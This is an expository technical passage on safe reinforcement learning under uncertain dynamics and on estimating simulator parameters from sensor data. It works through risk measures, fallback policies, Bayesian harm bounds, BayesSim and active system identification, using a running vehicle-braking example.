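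In the two-stage task from the previous section, for example, if every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, applying CVaR with α = 0.1 to the whole task gives a failure probability of 10.0%. Applying it to each stage separately gives a task failure probability of 18.1%, close to the 19% of the rectangular worst case.

The full worst-case criterion, which Bordais and Raskin call the universal semantics, is used in robust Markov decision processes and requires only a set that contains the true parameters. In *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty*, Chriat and Sun (2023) use a variant for engineers who have a distribution of disturbances but don't fully trust it. Their safety condition must hold on average under every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the assumed one. They concede that this may be too conservative and that their framework could also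 use a chance constraint.

### RAMU: risk measures over models

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn these ideas into a training method called RAMU. For each state and action, they assume a distribution over possible transition models. The Bellman equation for the expected future cost Q becomes

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ ρ( E[ Q(s′, a′) ] )

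Here E averages over the next state s′ and next action a′ under one model, and ρ is a risk measure that combines the results from different models. A similar equation for rewards emphasizes low values.

The risk measure must be *coherent*. Higher costs must never lower the risk, adding a fixed cost must add exactly that amount, and doubling all costs must double the risk. The risk of a weighted average of two costs must not exceed the same weighted average of their risks. The plain mean and CVaR both qualify. Every coherent measure equals the worst-case mean over some set of reweighted distributions, so Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU solves a robust problem without training an adversary. But the adversary implied by the proof chooses its weights separately for each state and action, so RAMU is conservative in the same way as rectangular sets.

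RAMU needs data from only one environment. For each recorded transition, it scales every coordinate of the change from s to s′ up or down by a random amount of up to 20%. It does this five times and estimates the future cost for each altered next state. It then averages the five estimates using weights from the Wang transform, a formula from insurance pricing. In the main experiments, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, from the highest cost to the lowest. In the braking example, the same transform gives a stopping distance of 12.2 m, so the manoeuvre only just fails.

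The five simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with a two-legged and a four-legged robot. Each run had 1,000 steps, and the expected number of steps that broke a safety rule, such as a limit on joint speed, had to stay at or below 100. Queeney and Benosman trained the policies in the nominal simulator and then varied one property of each system: the pole's length by up to 25%, the two-legged robot's torso length between 0.1 and 0.5 (nominally 0.3), and the four-legged robot's torso density by up to 50%. The table gives rewards and costs relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

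| Method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU with the Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, correct property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

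Averaging over several models accounts for 23 of the 29 percentage points of RAMU's gain in safety, and putting extra weight on bad models accounts for the other 6. Domain randomization did well when it varied the property that later changed in the tests, even though it trained on only the middle half of the range. It hardly helped when it varied a different property, such as friction instead of torso length. RAMU used no information about which property would change. The adversarial method was slightly safer, but an adversary was in control 5% of the time during training, which would be dangerous on real hardware.

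In a test on two of the tasks, larger random changes made the policies safer but reduced their rewards. Even RAMU's policies exceeded the budget in a fifth of the tests.

### Safe policies and safe actions

A budget of 100 violations per run makes sense for joint speeds, which a robot can bring back down, but not for collisions. The budget also applies to the policy as a whole. For irreversible failures, an engineer may want to judge each action by whether it leaves recovery possible.

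The two judgements can differ. Suppose the vehicle is now 17.5 m from the obstacle, travelling at 10 m/s. Coasting for another 0.1 s has zero cost but leaves only 16.5 m, and the vehicle needs 17.0 m to stop on the slipperiest road. Coasting is therefore unsafe, even though any collision would come more than a second later. At 40 m the same action is safe because the vehicle still has enough room to brake. But a policy that coasts forever is unsafe at any distance because it never brakes.

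Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. Their example is a helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover by itself after a crash. A learning policy is safe at level 0.95, say, if a return policy brings the helicopter home with probability at least 0.95 when the experimenters recall it at a random time. This probability accounts for both the randomness of flight and the uncertainty about the dynamics. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the learner follows a related rule, accepting a new state only if a path leads back to the known safe states through states already judged safe.

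When some risk is acceptable, judging actions one at a time can be misleading. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a system in which the same action belongs both to a policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 and to one that is certain to end in a trap. The policies differ in what they do next and how often they take the risk. An action with a 1% chance of disaster meets a 95% safety requirement if the robot takes it once, but repeating it a hundred times raises the chance of disaster to 63%. A test of single actions must therefore track the risk already taken, unless it requires recovery to be certain every time.

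Even deciding whether any policy has the required chance of return is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan with the averaged model but subtract a penalty wherever the possible models disagree. The resulting condition is stricter than the original, so every policy that meets it is safe, but some safe policies may not meet it.

### A fallback for each value, or one fallback for all

The phrase "recovery remains possible" hides an ambiguity when the parameters ξ are unknown. It can mean either of these claims:

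- For every value of ξ, some fallback works.
- Some fallback works for every value of ξ.

Requiring one fallback that works for every value is stricter than requiring a working fallback for each value, because different values may need different fallbacks. The braking example doesn't show this difference because braking as hard as possible is the best response for every μ.

A different vehicle's brakes have failed, and its steering may be reversed, in which case a command to turn left turns it right. It is heading for an obstacle at 10 m/s, and the only way past is on the left. Commanding left works if the steering is normal, and commanding right works if it is reversed. Each case has a fallback, but a driver who must choose one command and stick to it has none that works in both. Choosing by coin toss gives a 50% chance of escape in either case.

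Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety requires a single return policy for all the possible models. They use an example to show why it isn't enough for a way back to exist in each model. A robot can move to a place from which the way back leads up in one model and left in the other. They count the move as unsafe because the robot wouldn't know which way to go.

### Learning which fallback to use

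A fallback can also include observation. The driver can turn the wheel slightly, see which way the vehicle moves and then steer fully in the correct direction. This single policy works for both kinds of steering, provided there is enough room.

Suppose the vehicle must move 2 m sideways and can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². That takes 1 s, during which it travels 10 m forwards. If the slight turn takes 0.2 s to reveal the direction and barely moves the vehicle sideways, the driver needs another 2 m. From 12 m or more, one fallback works for both cases. Between 10 m and 12 m, each case still has its own fallback, but the driver can't find out in time which one to use. Observation also helps only if the test is harmless, and on the edge of a cliff, even a slight turn in the wrong direction may take the vehicle over.

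Bordais and Raskin illustrate the value of observation with a card game. A deck holds two cards of one type and one of another, and the player must name the more common type. Without looking, the player can guarantee only a 50% chance of being right. But the player may first draw a card as many times as they like, putting it back each time. Naming the type drawn most often succeeds 74% of the time after three draws and 88% after eleven. More draws bring the chance as close to 100% as the player likes, but it never reaches 100% because any finite series of draws may be misleading. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) shows that a controller that has to succeed in every environment may need unlimited memory.

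Bordais and Raskin also prove that, for a finite number of environments and a broad class of goals, the best success rate a controller can guarantee in every environment equals the best average success rate it can achieve under the least favourable prior. When the steering may be reversed and the controller has no time to observe, that prior is 50–50 and both values are one half.

Under any other prior, a low average failure probability guarantees less. If the average is 0.1% and ice has a prior probability of 1%, the failure probability on ice could be as high as 10%. If the average is 1%, the vehicle could fail every time it drives on ice.

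Vahs and colleagues built a controller that learns in this way and tested it on a small quadrotor carrying a load on a line of unknown length. The controller keeps a collection of plausible parameter values and updates it as the drone flies. To check a plan, it draws values from the collection and simulates the plan with each one. A 90% safety requirement needs at least nine draws, and with exactly nine, the plan must be safe in all of them. The controller prepares a more cautious backup plan in parallel. In the test, the drone flew carefully at first and took shortcuts once the controller's estimate of the line's length improved.

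The guarantee assumes that the draws come from the true posterior, but a finite collection of values only approximates it, as Vahs and colleagues acknowledge. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a particular plan is 90% safe, because the theorem's probability is taken over both the random draws and the true parameter. In the braking example, the chance of a collision is 25%, yet nine random values of μ all allow a stop within 12 m about 7.5% of the time.

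### Bounding harm with a posterior over theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask whether a program can calculate an upper limit on the harm an action would do under the true dynamics without knowing them. Their long-term aim is a guardrail for powerful AI systems, but the argument also applies to a Markov decision process with unknown dynamics.

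The program starts with a list of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to everything the program might observe. In the braking example, a theory is a value of μ. Each theory has a prior probability, which the program updates exactly by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The designer decides what counts as harm. The crucial premise is that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero.

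Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Rejecting every action that any member considers dangerous would be safe, but even the most far-fetched theory could then block an action. The program therefore has to ignore theories that the data have discredited while still considering the true one.

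Their simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If all the theories are distinct, the posterior converges on the true theory τ\*, which after enough data has more weight than any other. Let P be the posterior weight of a theory, h its probability of harm, and τ′ the theory with the largest product of the two. Then

P(τ\*) h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′) h(τ′) ≥ P(τ\*) h(τ\*)

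The left inequality holds because no theory has more weight than τ\*, and the right one holds because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ\*) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ\*), so the harm predicted by τ′ is an upper bound on the true harm. But the result does not establish how much data is enough. A learner's observations are also rarely independent, because its actions depend on its earlier observations.

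The more general result does without independence. When the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior weight does not rise on average. It follows that the weight has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior value. The program can choose a threshold α smaller than this, keep every theory whose weight is at least α, and take the highest harm probability among them. With probability at least 1 − δ, this maximum is an upper bound on the true harm at every step. (The paper's exact rule compares each theory's weight with the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, so it may keep a few more.)

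In the braking example, suppose the list contains eleven values of μ, from 0.30 to 0.80 in steps of 0.05, each with a prior of 1/11. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.45%. Before any measurement, all eleven values remain and the bound equals the worst case. Suppose a sensor then measures μ as 0.6, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.08. The weights of 0.30 and 0.35 fall to 0.02% and 0.19%, so the program drops them. The value 0.40 stays on the list with a weight of 1.1%, and at that value the vehicle needs 12.7 m to stop. If braking starts 12 m away, the collision probability averaged over the posterior is 1.3%, but the cautious bound is still 100%. If it starts 13 m away, the bound is zero.

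The threshold depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which is unknown, so it has to be set for the least probable theory that the program should be protected against. With 1,001 values of μ instead of eleven, the threshold drops to 0.005%, and the program takes longer to rule out the slippery roads. If μ can take any value in a continuous range, each exact value has a prior probability of zero and the proof no longer applies. Using a list of eleven values doesn't fully solve this, since the true value may not be on the list (it may be 0.437, for example).

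Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior can fail to settle on any theory when the true one has no prior weight. In their example, a coin is fair, but the program considers only two theories, such as that heads comes up 60% of the time or 40% of the time. As the tosses continue, the posterior comes arbitrarily close to certainty in one wrong theory, then in the other, and keeps switching forever.

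The bounds were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The reward from each arm depended on a hidden list of ten binary digits, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a limit, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a chosen level.

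Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when this level was 10%. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion, so a bound on the risk of each action does not by itself bound the risk of an episode. The guardrail based on the general result was safe but blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, and it blocked few actions and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to 1. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average.

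With a prior of 1/1,024 for each theory, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. In practice, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But when α was large, this held mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk.

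## Estimating simulator parameters from sensor data

The example with eleven friction values assumed a sensor that measures μ directly, but vehicles and robots rarely have one. Their sensors measure wheel speeds, accelerations and joint angles, and engineers have to estimate friction, mass or delay from these measurements.

If μ is the only unknown, one recorded stop is enough to estimate it. A vehicle that brakes from 10 m/s and stops after 10.2 m must have μ = 10² / (2 × 9.81 × 10.2) = 0.50. A speedometer that reads 2% too high would raise this estimate by about 4%, because μ is proportional to the square of the speed.

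### Finding the best match

A legged robot has dozens of unknown parameters, and there is no formula to rearrange. Engineers instead search for the parameters ξ with which the simulator best reproduces a recording:

minimise over ξ: Σₜ ‖ f(sₜ, aₜ, ξ) − sₜ₊₁ ‖²

Here sₜ and aₜ are the recorded state and action at step t, f gives the simulated next state, and the double bars denote the size of the difference. Control engineers call estimating parameters this way *system identification*. According to Muratore and colleagues, the earliest work in robotics used linear regression, because the equations of motion for rigid bodies are linear in certain combinations of masses, moments of inertia and lengths. Researchers soon found that the regression could return physically implausible values.

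*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SPI, which cuts the recording into short clips. For each candidate ξ, the simulator starts from the real state at the beginning of a clip and replays the recorded control inputs. The program then adds up the differences between the simulated and recorded states. A graphics processor can test many candidates at once. A search algorithm called CMA-ES draws new candidates around the best ones and repeats the process until the estimate settles. The program searches over ten transformed numbers that always correspond to a physically possible distribution of mass.

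Very short clips miss effects that build up over time, while in long ones the simulated robot becomes unstable as it replays inputs without feedback. Sobanbabu and colleagues got the best results by varying the clip length at random between 0.05 and 2 seconds.

The search returns one value for each parameter, with no indication of how wrong it might be. An engineer who wants an uncertainty set or a risk measure needs a posterior distribution over the parameters.

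### Bayesian inference without a likelihood

Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

p(ξ | x) ∝ p(x | ξ) p(ξ)

where x is the recorded data and p(ξ) is the prior. The term p(x | ξ) is the *likelihood*, which is the probability of recording x if the parameters are ξ. In the example with eleven friction values, the likelihood was a simple bell curve. A simulator with contacts, delays and random disturbances can produce trajectories for any ξ, but it usually provides no formula for the probability of a given trajectory.

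*Approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC) uses trial and error instead. The simplest version draws ξ from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps ξ if the simulated data lie within a tolerance ε of the real data. The values it keeps approximate the posterior.

Suppose μ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 and the vehicle stopped after 10.2 m. With a tolerance of 0.5 m, ABC keeps values between 0.476 and 0.525, or about one draw in ten. The braking simulator has no random noise, so the exact answer is 0.50 and the width of this range comes entirely from the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.05 m makes the range ten times narrower, but ABC then keeps only one draw in a hundred. The share of draws kept also falls quickly as the number of parameters grows. If ten parameters each had a one-in-ten chance of being close enough, independently of the others, ABC would keep one draw in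 ten billion.

### BayesSim

Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, presented a method that learns from every simulation instead of discarding most of them. It adapts a 2016 technique by George Papamakarios and Iain Murray, and works as follows:

1. Draw many parameter settings from a distribution p̃(ξ), called the *proposal prior*. This can be the prior itself, or it can concentrate on values that look promising.
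2. Run the simulator with each setting and reduce the resulting trajectory to a short list of summary statistics, x. BayesSim uses the mean and variance of the step-to-step changes in the state, and the dot products of these changes with the actions.
3. Train a model q(ξ | x) that takes the summary and returns a probability distribution over the parameters. The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, and their centres, widths and weights all depend on x. Training maximises the average log probability that the model assigns to the parameters that actually produced each x.
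4. Record the real system, compute the same summary statistics xʳ, and evaluate q(ξ | xʳ).
5. Multiply the result by p(ξ) / p̃(ξ) and rescale it so that the total probability is 1.

Training produces a posterior because different parameters can lead to similar summaries. The model scores best when the distribution it returns for a summary x matches the distribution of the parameters that led to x.

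Step 5 corrects for simulating some parameter values more often than others. If the proposal prior is twice as high at μ = 0.5 as at μ = 0.4, the trained model will give 0.5 twice as much weight relative to 0.4 as it should. When the prior is uniform and the proposal is a bell curve, the correction subtracts the proposal's inverse variance from that of each fitted curve. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.05 for the fitted curve and 0.10 for the proposal, the result is 400 − 100 = 300, which corresponds to a corrected standard deviation of 0.058. If the data contain little information about a parameter, the fitted curve may be slightly wider than the proposal, in which case the formula gives a negative variance and the correction fails.

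In an introductory example, Ramos and colleagues used BayesSim to estimate the length and mass of a pole balanced on a simulated cart. After 1,000 simulations, the posterior had several peaks, because a long, light pole can behave much like a shorter, heavier one.

They then compared methods on seven simulated problems, scoring each posterior by its log density at the true parameter value. The table shows five of the eleven parameters. The "no data" column gives the score of a uniform distribution over the prior range, assuming natural logarithms.

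| Parameter | No data | Rejection ABC | BayesSim, random features | BayesSim, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction of a sliding puck | 0.11 | 1.01 | 2.39 | 2.11 |
| Pole mass | −0.64 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Pole length | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.61 | −0.66 |
| Acrobot, mass of second link | −0.41 | 1.83 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| Acrobot, length of second link | 0.00 | −0.52 | −0.15 | −0.67 |

The better version of BayesSim assigned the true value of the puck's friction about four times the probability density that ABC did. It did hardly better than the prior for the pole length, and every method did worse than the prior for the length of the second link of the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint.

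Ramos and colleagues also used the posterior for domain randomization with a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm pushed an object across a table and could correct its mistakes along the way. A policy trained on the whole prior range of friction coefficients did very well. In the other task, the arm had a single chance to slide a puck to a target. A policy trained on the whole range did poorly, while one trained on the posterior earned much higher rewards near the true friction. Knowing the friction matters more when errors can't be corrected, as when a vehicle is already braking as hard as it can.

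The simulator itself generated the "real" observations in these tests, using the true parameters, so the tests did not show how well BayesSim works when the simulator has structural errors.

### Successors to BayesSim

Other researchers soon used the method with physical measurements. *Inferring the Material Properties of Granular Media for Robotic Tasks* (2020) estimated two friction coefficients and the bounciness of real grains. *A Bayesian Treatment of Real-to-Sim for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2021) extended BayesSim to soft objects and allowed tilted bell curves in the mixture. One tilted curve can represent a trade-off such as "longer but lighter", which the original method had to build from several untilted curves.

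*Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025), which studies robots handling ropes and similar objects, still uses BayesSim as a baseline. Its own method adjusts the range of permitted parameters during inference. This helps because inference cannot recover a value that the prior rules out, however much data is available.

More recent methods use more flexible distributions. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Yu and Liu, 2026) replaces the mixture with *flow matching*, which trains a neural network to turn random noise into plausible parameter values in a few steps. Yu and Liu tested it on five simulated robots with 9 to 39 physical parameters, together with errors in a terrain or depth map of 128 by 128 points. In all ten combinations of robot and terrain, its posteriors were more accurate than those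 of several alternatives, including BayesSim's mixture model. Accuracy fell on rough ground and as the number of parameters grew.

### When the data cannot separate two parameters

A better inference method can't recover information that the recording doesn't contain. A set of parameters is *identifiable* if the available data could, in principle, distinguish its true values from all others. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, explain the problem with a model that has two unknown parameters:

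x′ = x + θu − φv + noise

Here x is the state, x′ is the next state, u is the control input and v is the velocity. The parameter θ determines how strongly the input acts, and φ is the damping.

Suppose a controller always sets the input to twice the velocity, so u = 2v. Then θu − φv equals (2θ − φ)v, and the data depend only on 2θ − φ. The pairs (θ, φ) = (0.1, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.2) both give 2θ − φ = 0.1, so they fit every such recording equally well. But with the input switched off, the first pair predicts a change of −0.1v per step and the second predicts −0.2v. More data with u = 2v cannot distinguish them. A search for the best match may return either pair. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior alone determines how the probability is divided among pairs with the same value of 2θ − φ.

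The braking vehicle has the same problem if both μ and the brake delay are unknown. With μ = 0.5 and a delay of 0.2 s, it stops from 10 m/s in 12.2 m, but it would stop in the same distance with μ = 0.6 and a delay of 0.37 s. More stops from 10 m/s can't distinguish the two pairs, but a single accurately measured stop from another speed can.

Sometimes the vehicle has to come close to its limits before the data help to estimate the friction coefficient μ. In gentle braking, the tyres grip and the deceleration depends on the brake pressure, not on μ. A deceleration of 2 m/s² without slipping shows only that μ is at least 0.20, which we already knew. At 4 m/s², the lower bound rises to 0.41. The most informative test is therefore one of the most dangerous to run.

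An unidentifiable parameter is harmless if it doesn't affect the decision, as with the vehicle's mass in full braking.

### Measuring what the data can separate

*Fisher information* measures how strongly the expected data respond to a small change in the parameters, relative to the noise. If each next state has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the Fisher information matrix is

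F = (1/σ²) Σₜ JₜᵀJₜ

where Jₜ contains the derivatives of the predicted next state with respect to each parameter. In the two-parameter model these are u and −v, so the entries of F are

F_θθ = Σu²/σ², F_φφ = Σv²/σ², F_θφ = −Σuv/σ²

F_θθ and F_φφ measure the information about each parameter when the other is known. F_θφ measures how far their effects overlap.

The *Cramér–Rao bound* states that the covariance matrix of any unbiased estimator is at least F⁻¹. (An estimator is unbiased if its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.) If θ were the only unknown, its standard error could be no smaller than 1/√F_θθ. When φ is unknown too, F_θθ has to be replaced by the *Schur complement*

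S_θ = F_θθ − F_θφ² / F_φφ

S_θ is the information about θ left after allowing for every change in φ that could imitate the effect of θ. The smallest possible standard error for θ becomes 1/√S_θ.

The next table applies the formulas to three constructed recordings of 100 steps, with σ = 0.05.

| Recording | F_θθ | S_θ | Smallest standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 2 and v = 1 throughout | 160,000 | 0 | no finite limit |
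| u alternates between 1.9 and 2.1, v = 1 | 160,400 | 400 | 0.05 |
| half with u = 2, v = 0; half with u = 0, v = 1 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0.0035 |

In the recording where u varies slightly, θ is identifiable in principle. But if the true value of θ is 0.1, a standard error of 0.05 is half that value, and matching the precision of the last recording would take about 200 times as much data. The last recording has the lowest F_θθ but gives by far the best estimate, because the effects of input and damping can be separated in it.

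Shin and colleagues also calculate how an error in the estimate of one parameter affects the estimate of the other. If the estimate of φ is off by some amount, the best-fitting θ is off, on average, by that amount times Σuv/Σu². When u = 2v, the factor is one half, so an error of 0.1 in φ produces an error of 0.05 in θ.

They tested this by fitting the model to two simulated recordings, one with a steady push and one with inputs that alternated between strong and weak. Each fit matched its own recording with an error only slightly above the noise. But the parameters estimated from the steady push were far from the true ones and predicted a new trajectory badly. A close match to the recording is therefore weak evidence that the parameters are right, and predicting a different kind of motion is a better test.

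Fisher information describes only small changes around one guess of the parameters, so it can't reveal a very different setting that also fits the data. It also relies on the simulator and its noise model being correct.

### Choosing motions that reveal the parameters

Because the recording matters so much, researchers have begun to optimise the motions the robot performs. In SPI-Active, the full version of Sobanbabu and colleagues' method, the robot first performs hand-designed motions, and the program uses the data to make rough parameter estimates. The program then searches in simulation for commands that minimise the trace of F⁻¹, the sum of the lowest possible variances of the parameter estimates. The robot carries out these commands, and the program fits the parameters again. The search changes only the commands given to a fixed walking policy, such as speed and gait, because training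 a new policy to seek information could lead to erratic movements.

Sobanbabu and colleagues tested the method on a real Unitree Go2 four-legged robot carrying a 4.7 kg load, about a third of the robot's weight. They trained new policies with the estimated parameters and compared their errors with those of policies trained with the nominal model.

| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Velocity tracking | Attitude tracking |
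|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wider domain randomization | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| First stage only | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Both stages (SPI-Active) | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Estimating the parameters worked much better than randomizing them over a wider range, which made the robot's jumps considerably worse. The paper's headline improvements are 42–63%, but attitude tracking, where the robot follows commands to tilt its body, improved by only 27%.

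The optimised commands made the robot move faster and use more high-torque gaits, including pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together. On a G1 humanoid, Sobanbabu and colleagues used only the first stage, which reduced the error by 13%. They write that the humanoid's many dimensions and safety-critical dynamics make the second stage difficult.

Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design (IDTD), which Shin and colleagues published in October 2026, changes what the search optimises. The trace of F⁻¹ equals the sum of 1/Sᵢ over all the parameters, so SPI-Active already penalises motions that leave the parameters' effects hard to tell apart. But Sᵢ also rises when the robot moves more vigorously, because it is the raw information Fᵢᵢ multiplied by the share of that information that changes in other parameters can't reproduce. In the table of constructed recordings, this share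 is 0.25% when u varies slightly and 100% when pushing and coasting alternate. IDTD divides Sᵢ by Fᵢᵢ raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, which gives the share more weight relative to vigour.

IDTD also divides a ten-second motion into five segments and gives each parameter the score from its best segment. Joint friction can then be inferred from one segment and mass from another. The search maximises the sum of the logarithms of these scores, so a single score near zero sharply lowers the total.

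In theory, this could make the estimates worse. If the fitting procedure reached the Cramér–Rao bound, SPI-Active's objective would already minimise the total variance, and a less vigorous motion would lose useful information. In practice, when a search covers dozens of parameters, errors in one parameter cause errors in others, so the evidence for IDTD is experimental.

In simulation, where the true parameters are known, Shin and colleagues compared IDTD with SPI-Active and three other methods. E-optimal design improves the estimate of the worst-measured combination of parameters, QOED focuses on a selected subset, and the passive method uses standard commands without optimising them. The table gives the average error as a percentage of each parameter's search range.

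| Robot | Parameters | IDTD | SPI-Active | E-optimal | QOED | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 quadruped | 50 | 7.31 | 10.28 | 13.54 | 36.65 | 11.20 |
| G1 humanoid | 68 | 1.28 | 3.72 | 5.15 | 2.33 | 10.50 |
| Crazyflie quadrotor | 17 | 2.11 | 2.79 | 1.59 | 4.00 | 2.66 |

The paper reports that IDTD's error is on average 39.6% lower than that of the strongest earlier active method. This figure is the mean of the reductions relative to SPI-Active (29%, 66% and 24%), which was not the strongest rival on every robot. Compared with the best alternative for each robot, IDTD's error is 29% lower on the Go2 and 45% lower on the G1, but 33% higher on the Crazyflie.

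Its advantage also varied between parameters. For the friction under the Go2's feet, IDTD's error was 5.9% of the range, and the passive method's was 5.1%. With a range from 0.1 to 2.0, an error of 5.9% is about 0.11. If the braking vehicle's μ is 0.40 and the estimate is 0.51, the simulator predicts that the vehicle will stop in 10.0 m, when it actually needs 12.7 m.

Shin and colleagues then trained Go2 policies with the estimated parameters and tested the policies in simulation with the true parameters. The fall rate was 0.7% with IDTD, 1.8% with SPI-Active, 2.6% with the passive method and 22% with the nominal model. They left out E-optimal design and QOED because training with those estimates did not produce stable policies.

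The test on a real robot, a Booster K1 humanoid, involved estimating 60 parameters that describe its motors and joints. The true values were unknown, so Shin and colleagues measured how well each set of estimates predicted new recordings. IDTD reduced the prediction loss by 14.4% relative to the nominal model, compared with 11.9% for the passive method and 10.0% for SPI-Active. The average error in joint position fell only from 1.15 to 1.07 degrees. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that improvements in controlling the K1 remain limited, and suggest that the robot's onboard sensors may restrict which parameters they can identify.

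A robot can also choose its motions using a posterior rather than Fisher information. In *ASBI*, Kim and Matsubara (2025) had a robot arm pour beads or gravel from a bucket. Before each pour, the program simulated the possible actions and picked the one with the highest *information gain*, the expected reduction in the entropy (a measure of spread) of the distribution over the parameters. This accounts for the whole distribution, including separate peaks, but requires many simulations in every round. They assume that the simulator has the same dynamics as the real world, but theirs represented both materials as small cubes, a form of structural error, so the estimates describe cubes that pour like beads or gravel.

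### Sensors and ground in unknown environments

Sensor recordings are less reliable outside the laboratory. Aljalbout and colleagues report that sensor noise is often correlated over time and depends on motion, temperature, lighting and the surfaces in view. Depth cameras, for example, give less certain measurements at greater distances and lose data at the edges of objects. Many simulators instead draw noise from a simple bell curve, as they do for disturbances from the ground.

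Treating correlated errors as independent leads to false confidence. Suppose a friction sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.08. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the standard error to 0.008, but if the sensor also reads 0.05 too high every time, averaging doesn't remove that error. On a road where the friction coefficient μ is 0.40, the average will be near 0.45. The true value will appear to be about six standard errors away, so a guardrail that discards unlikely values would discard the correct one.

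Unmeasured states can also distort the estimates. On a 5% slope, gravity adds about 0.05 to the apparent friction coefficient when the vehicle brakes uphill and subtracts the same amount downhill. If μ is 0.50 and the vehicle doesn't measure the slope, it estimates 0.55 from an uphill stop and predicts a stopping distance of 9.3 m. Going back down the same road, it needs 11.3 m. Shin and colleagues had no external motion capture for the K1, so they did not try to estimate the body's inertia or centre of mass.

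Contact makes estimation difficult because it changes abruptly. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that surfaces can stick, slip or separate, and that friction varies with sliding speed. While a foot sticks to the ground, its motion may show only that the friction is high enough to hold it. At other times, a tiny change in a parameter can determine whether the foot slips, so the simulated trajectory changes suddenly. These sudden changes are one reason to use a derivative-free search such as CMA-ES. In Sobanbabu and colleagues' tests, a method that followed gradients through a differentiable simulator predicted joint angles 14% less accurately than the nominal model. They suggest that contact was partly responsible, along with differences between the two simulators used.

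Ambiguous sensor data can give a posterior with separate peaks. Suppose a camera shows a shiny road that has an 80% probability of being wet asphalt, with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.70, and a 20% probability of being partly frozen, with μ = 0.35. The mean is 0.63, which is wrong for both surfaces. The vehicle would stop in 8.1 m at that value but needs 14.6 m on the frozen road, so braking 12 m from an obstacle has a 20% chance of ending in a collision. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put that chance at only 7%. Representing both peaks is therefore important for safety, even when one is much smaller.

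The ground may also change along the route. An estimate based on a long stretch of dry road can be precise but wrong as soon as the road becomes icy. Yu and Liu's method uses a two-second window of recent data, which a detector compares with a window from normal operation. If the two differ enough, the program infers a new posterior and retrains the policy in simulation while the robot keeps driving. In simulated tests, the detector missed a few percent of the abnormal windows on flat ground and one in five on rough ground. Two seconds is reasonable for a slow robot, but the braking vehicle covers 20 m in that time, more than the 17.0 m it needs to stop on the slipperiest road.

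Yu and Liu tested the system on a real Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, with a broken front-left axle. On snow, the posterior for that wheel's damping centred on zero, as expected for a wheel that spins freely, and the average friction estimate for all four wheels was 0.4. The robot then had to drive figures of eight on snow, mud and wet grass, nine times in each of three outdoor settings. Retraining on the real recordings alone gave a success rate of 26%. Estimating the physical parameters and retraining in simulation raised it to 52%. Also estimating errors in the terrain map and the remaining differences between simulated and real motion raised it to 70%.

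When engineers can't estimate an important parameter, they can assume the worst case. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues trained a tracked rescue rover that tilts two pairs of flippers to climb over obstacles. The policy's only inputs were the pitch of the body and the height of the ground about 20 cm ahead, taken from a map built from laser scans, so it had no direct information about how the tracks gripped the surface. They estimated most of the simulator's parameters by hand. For very influential unknowns, their rule is to run the simulation with several values and keep the worst outcome. They allow the simulator to classify a safe policy as unsafe, but never the reverse. The simulator can meet this requirement only if the chosen values cover the real conditions closely enough.

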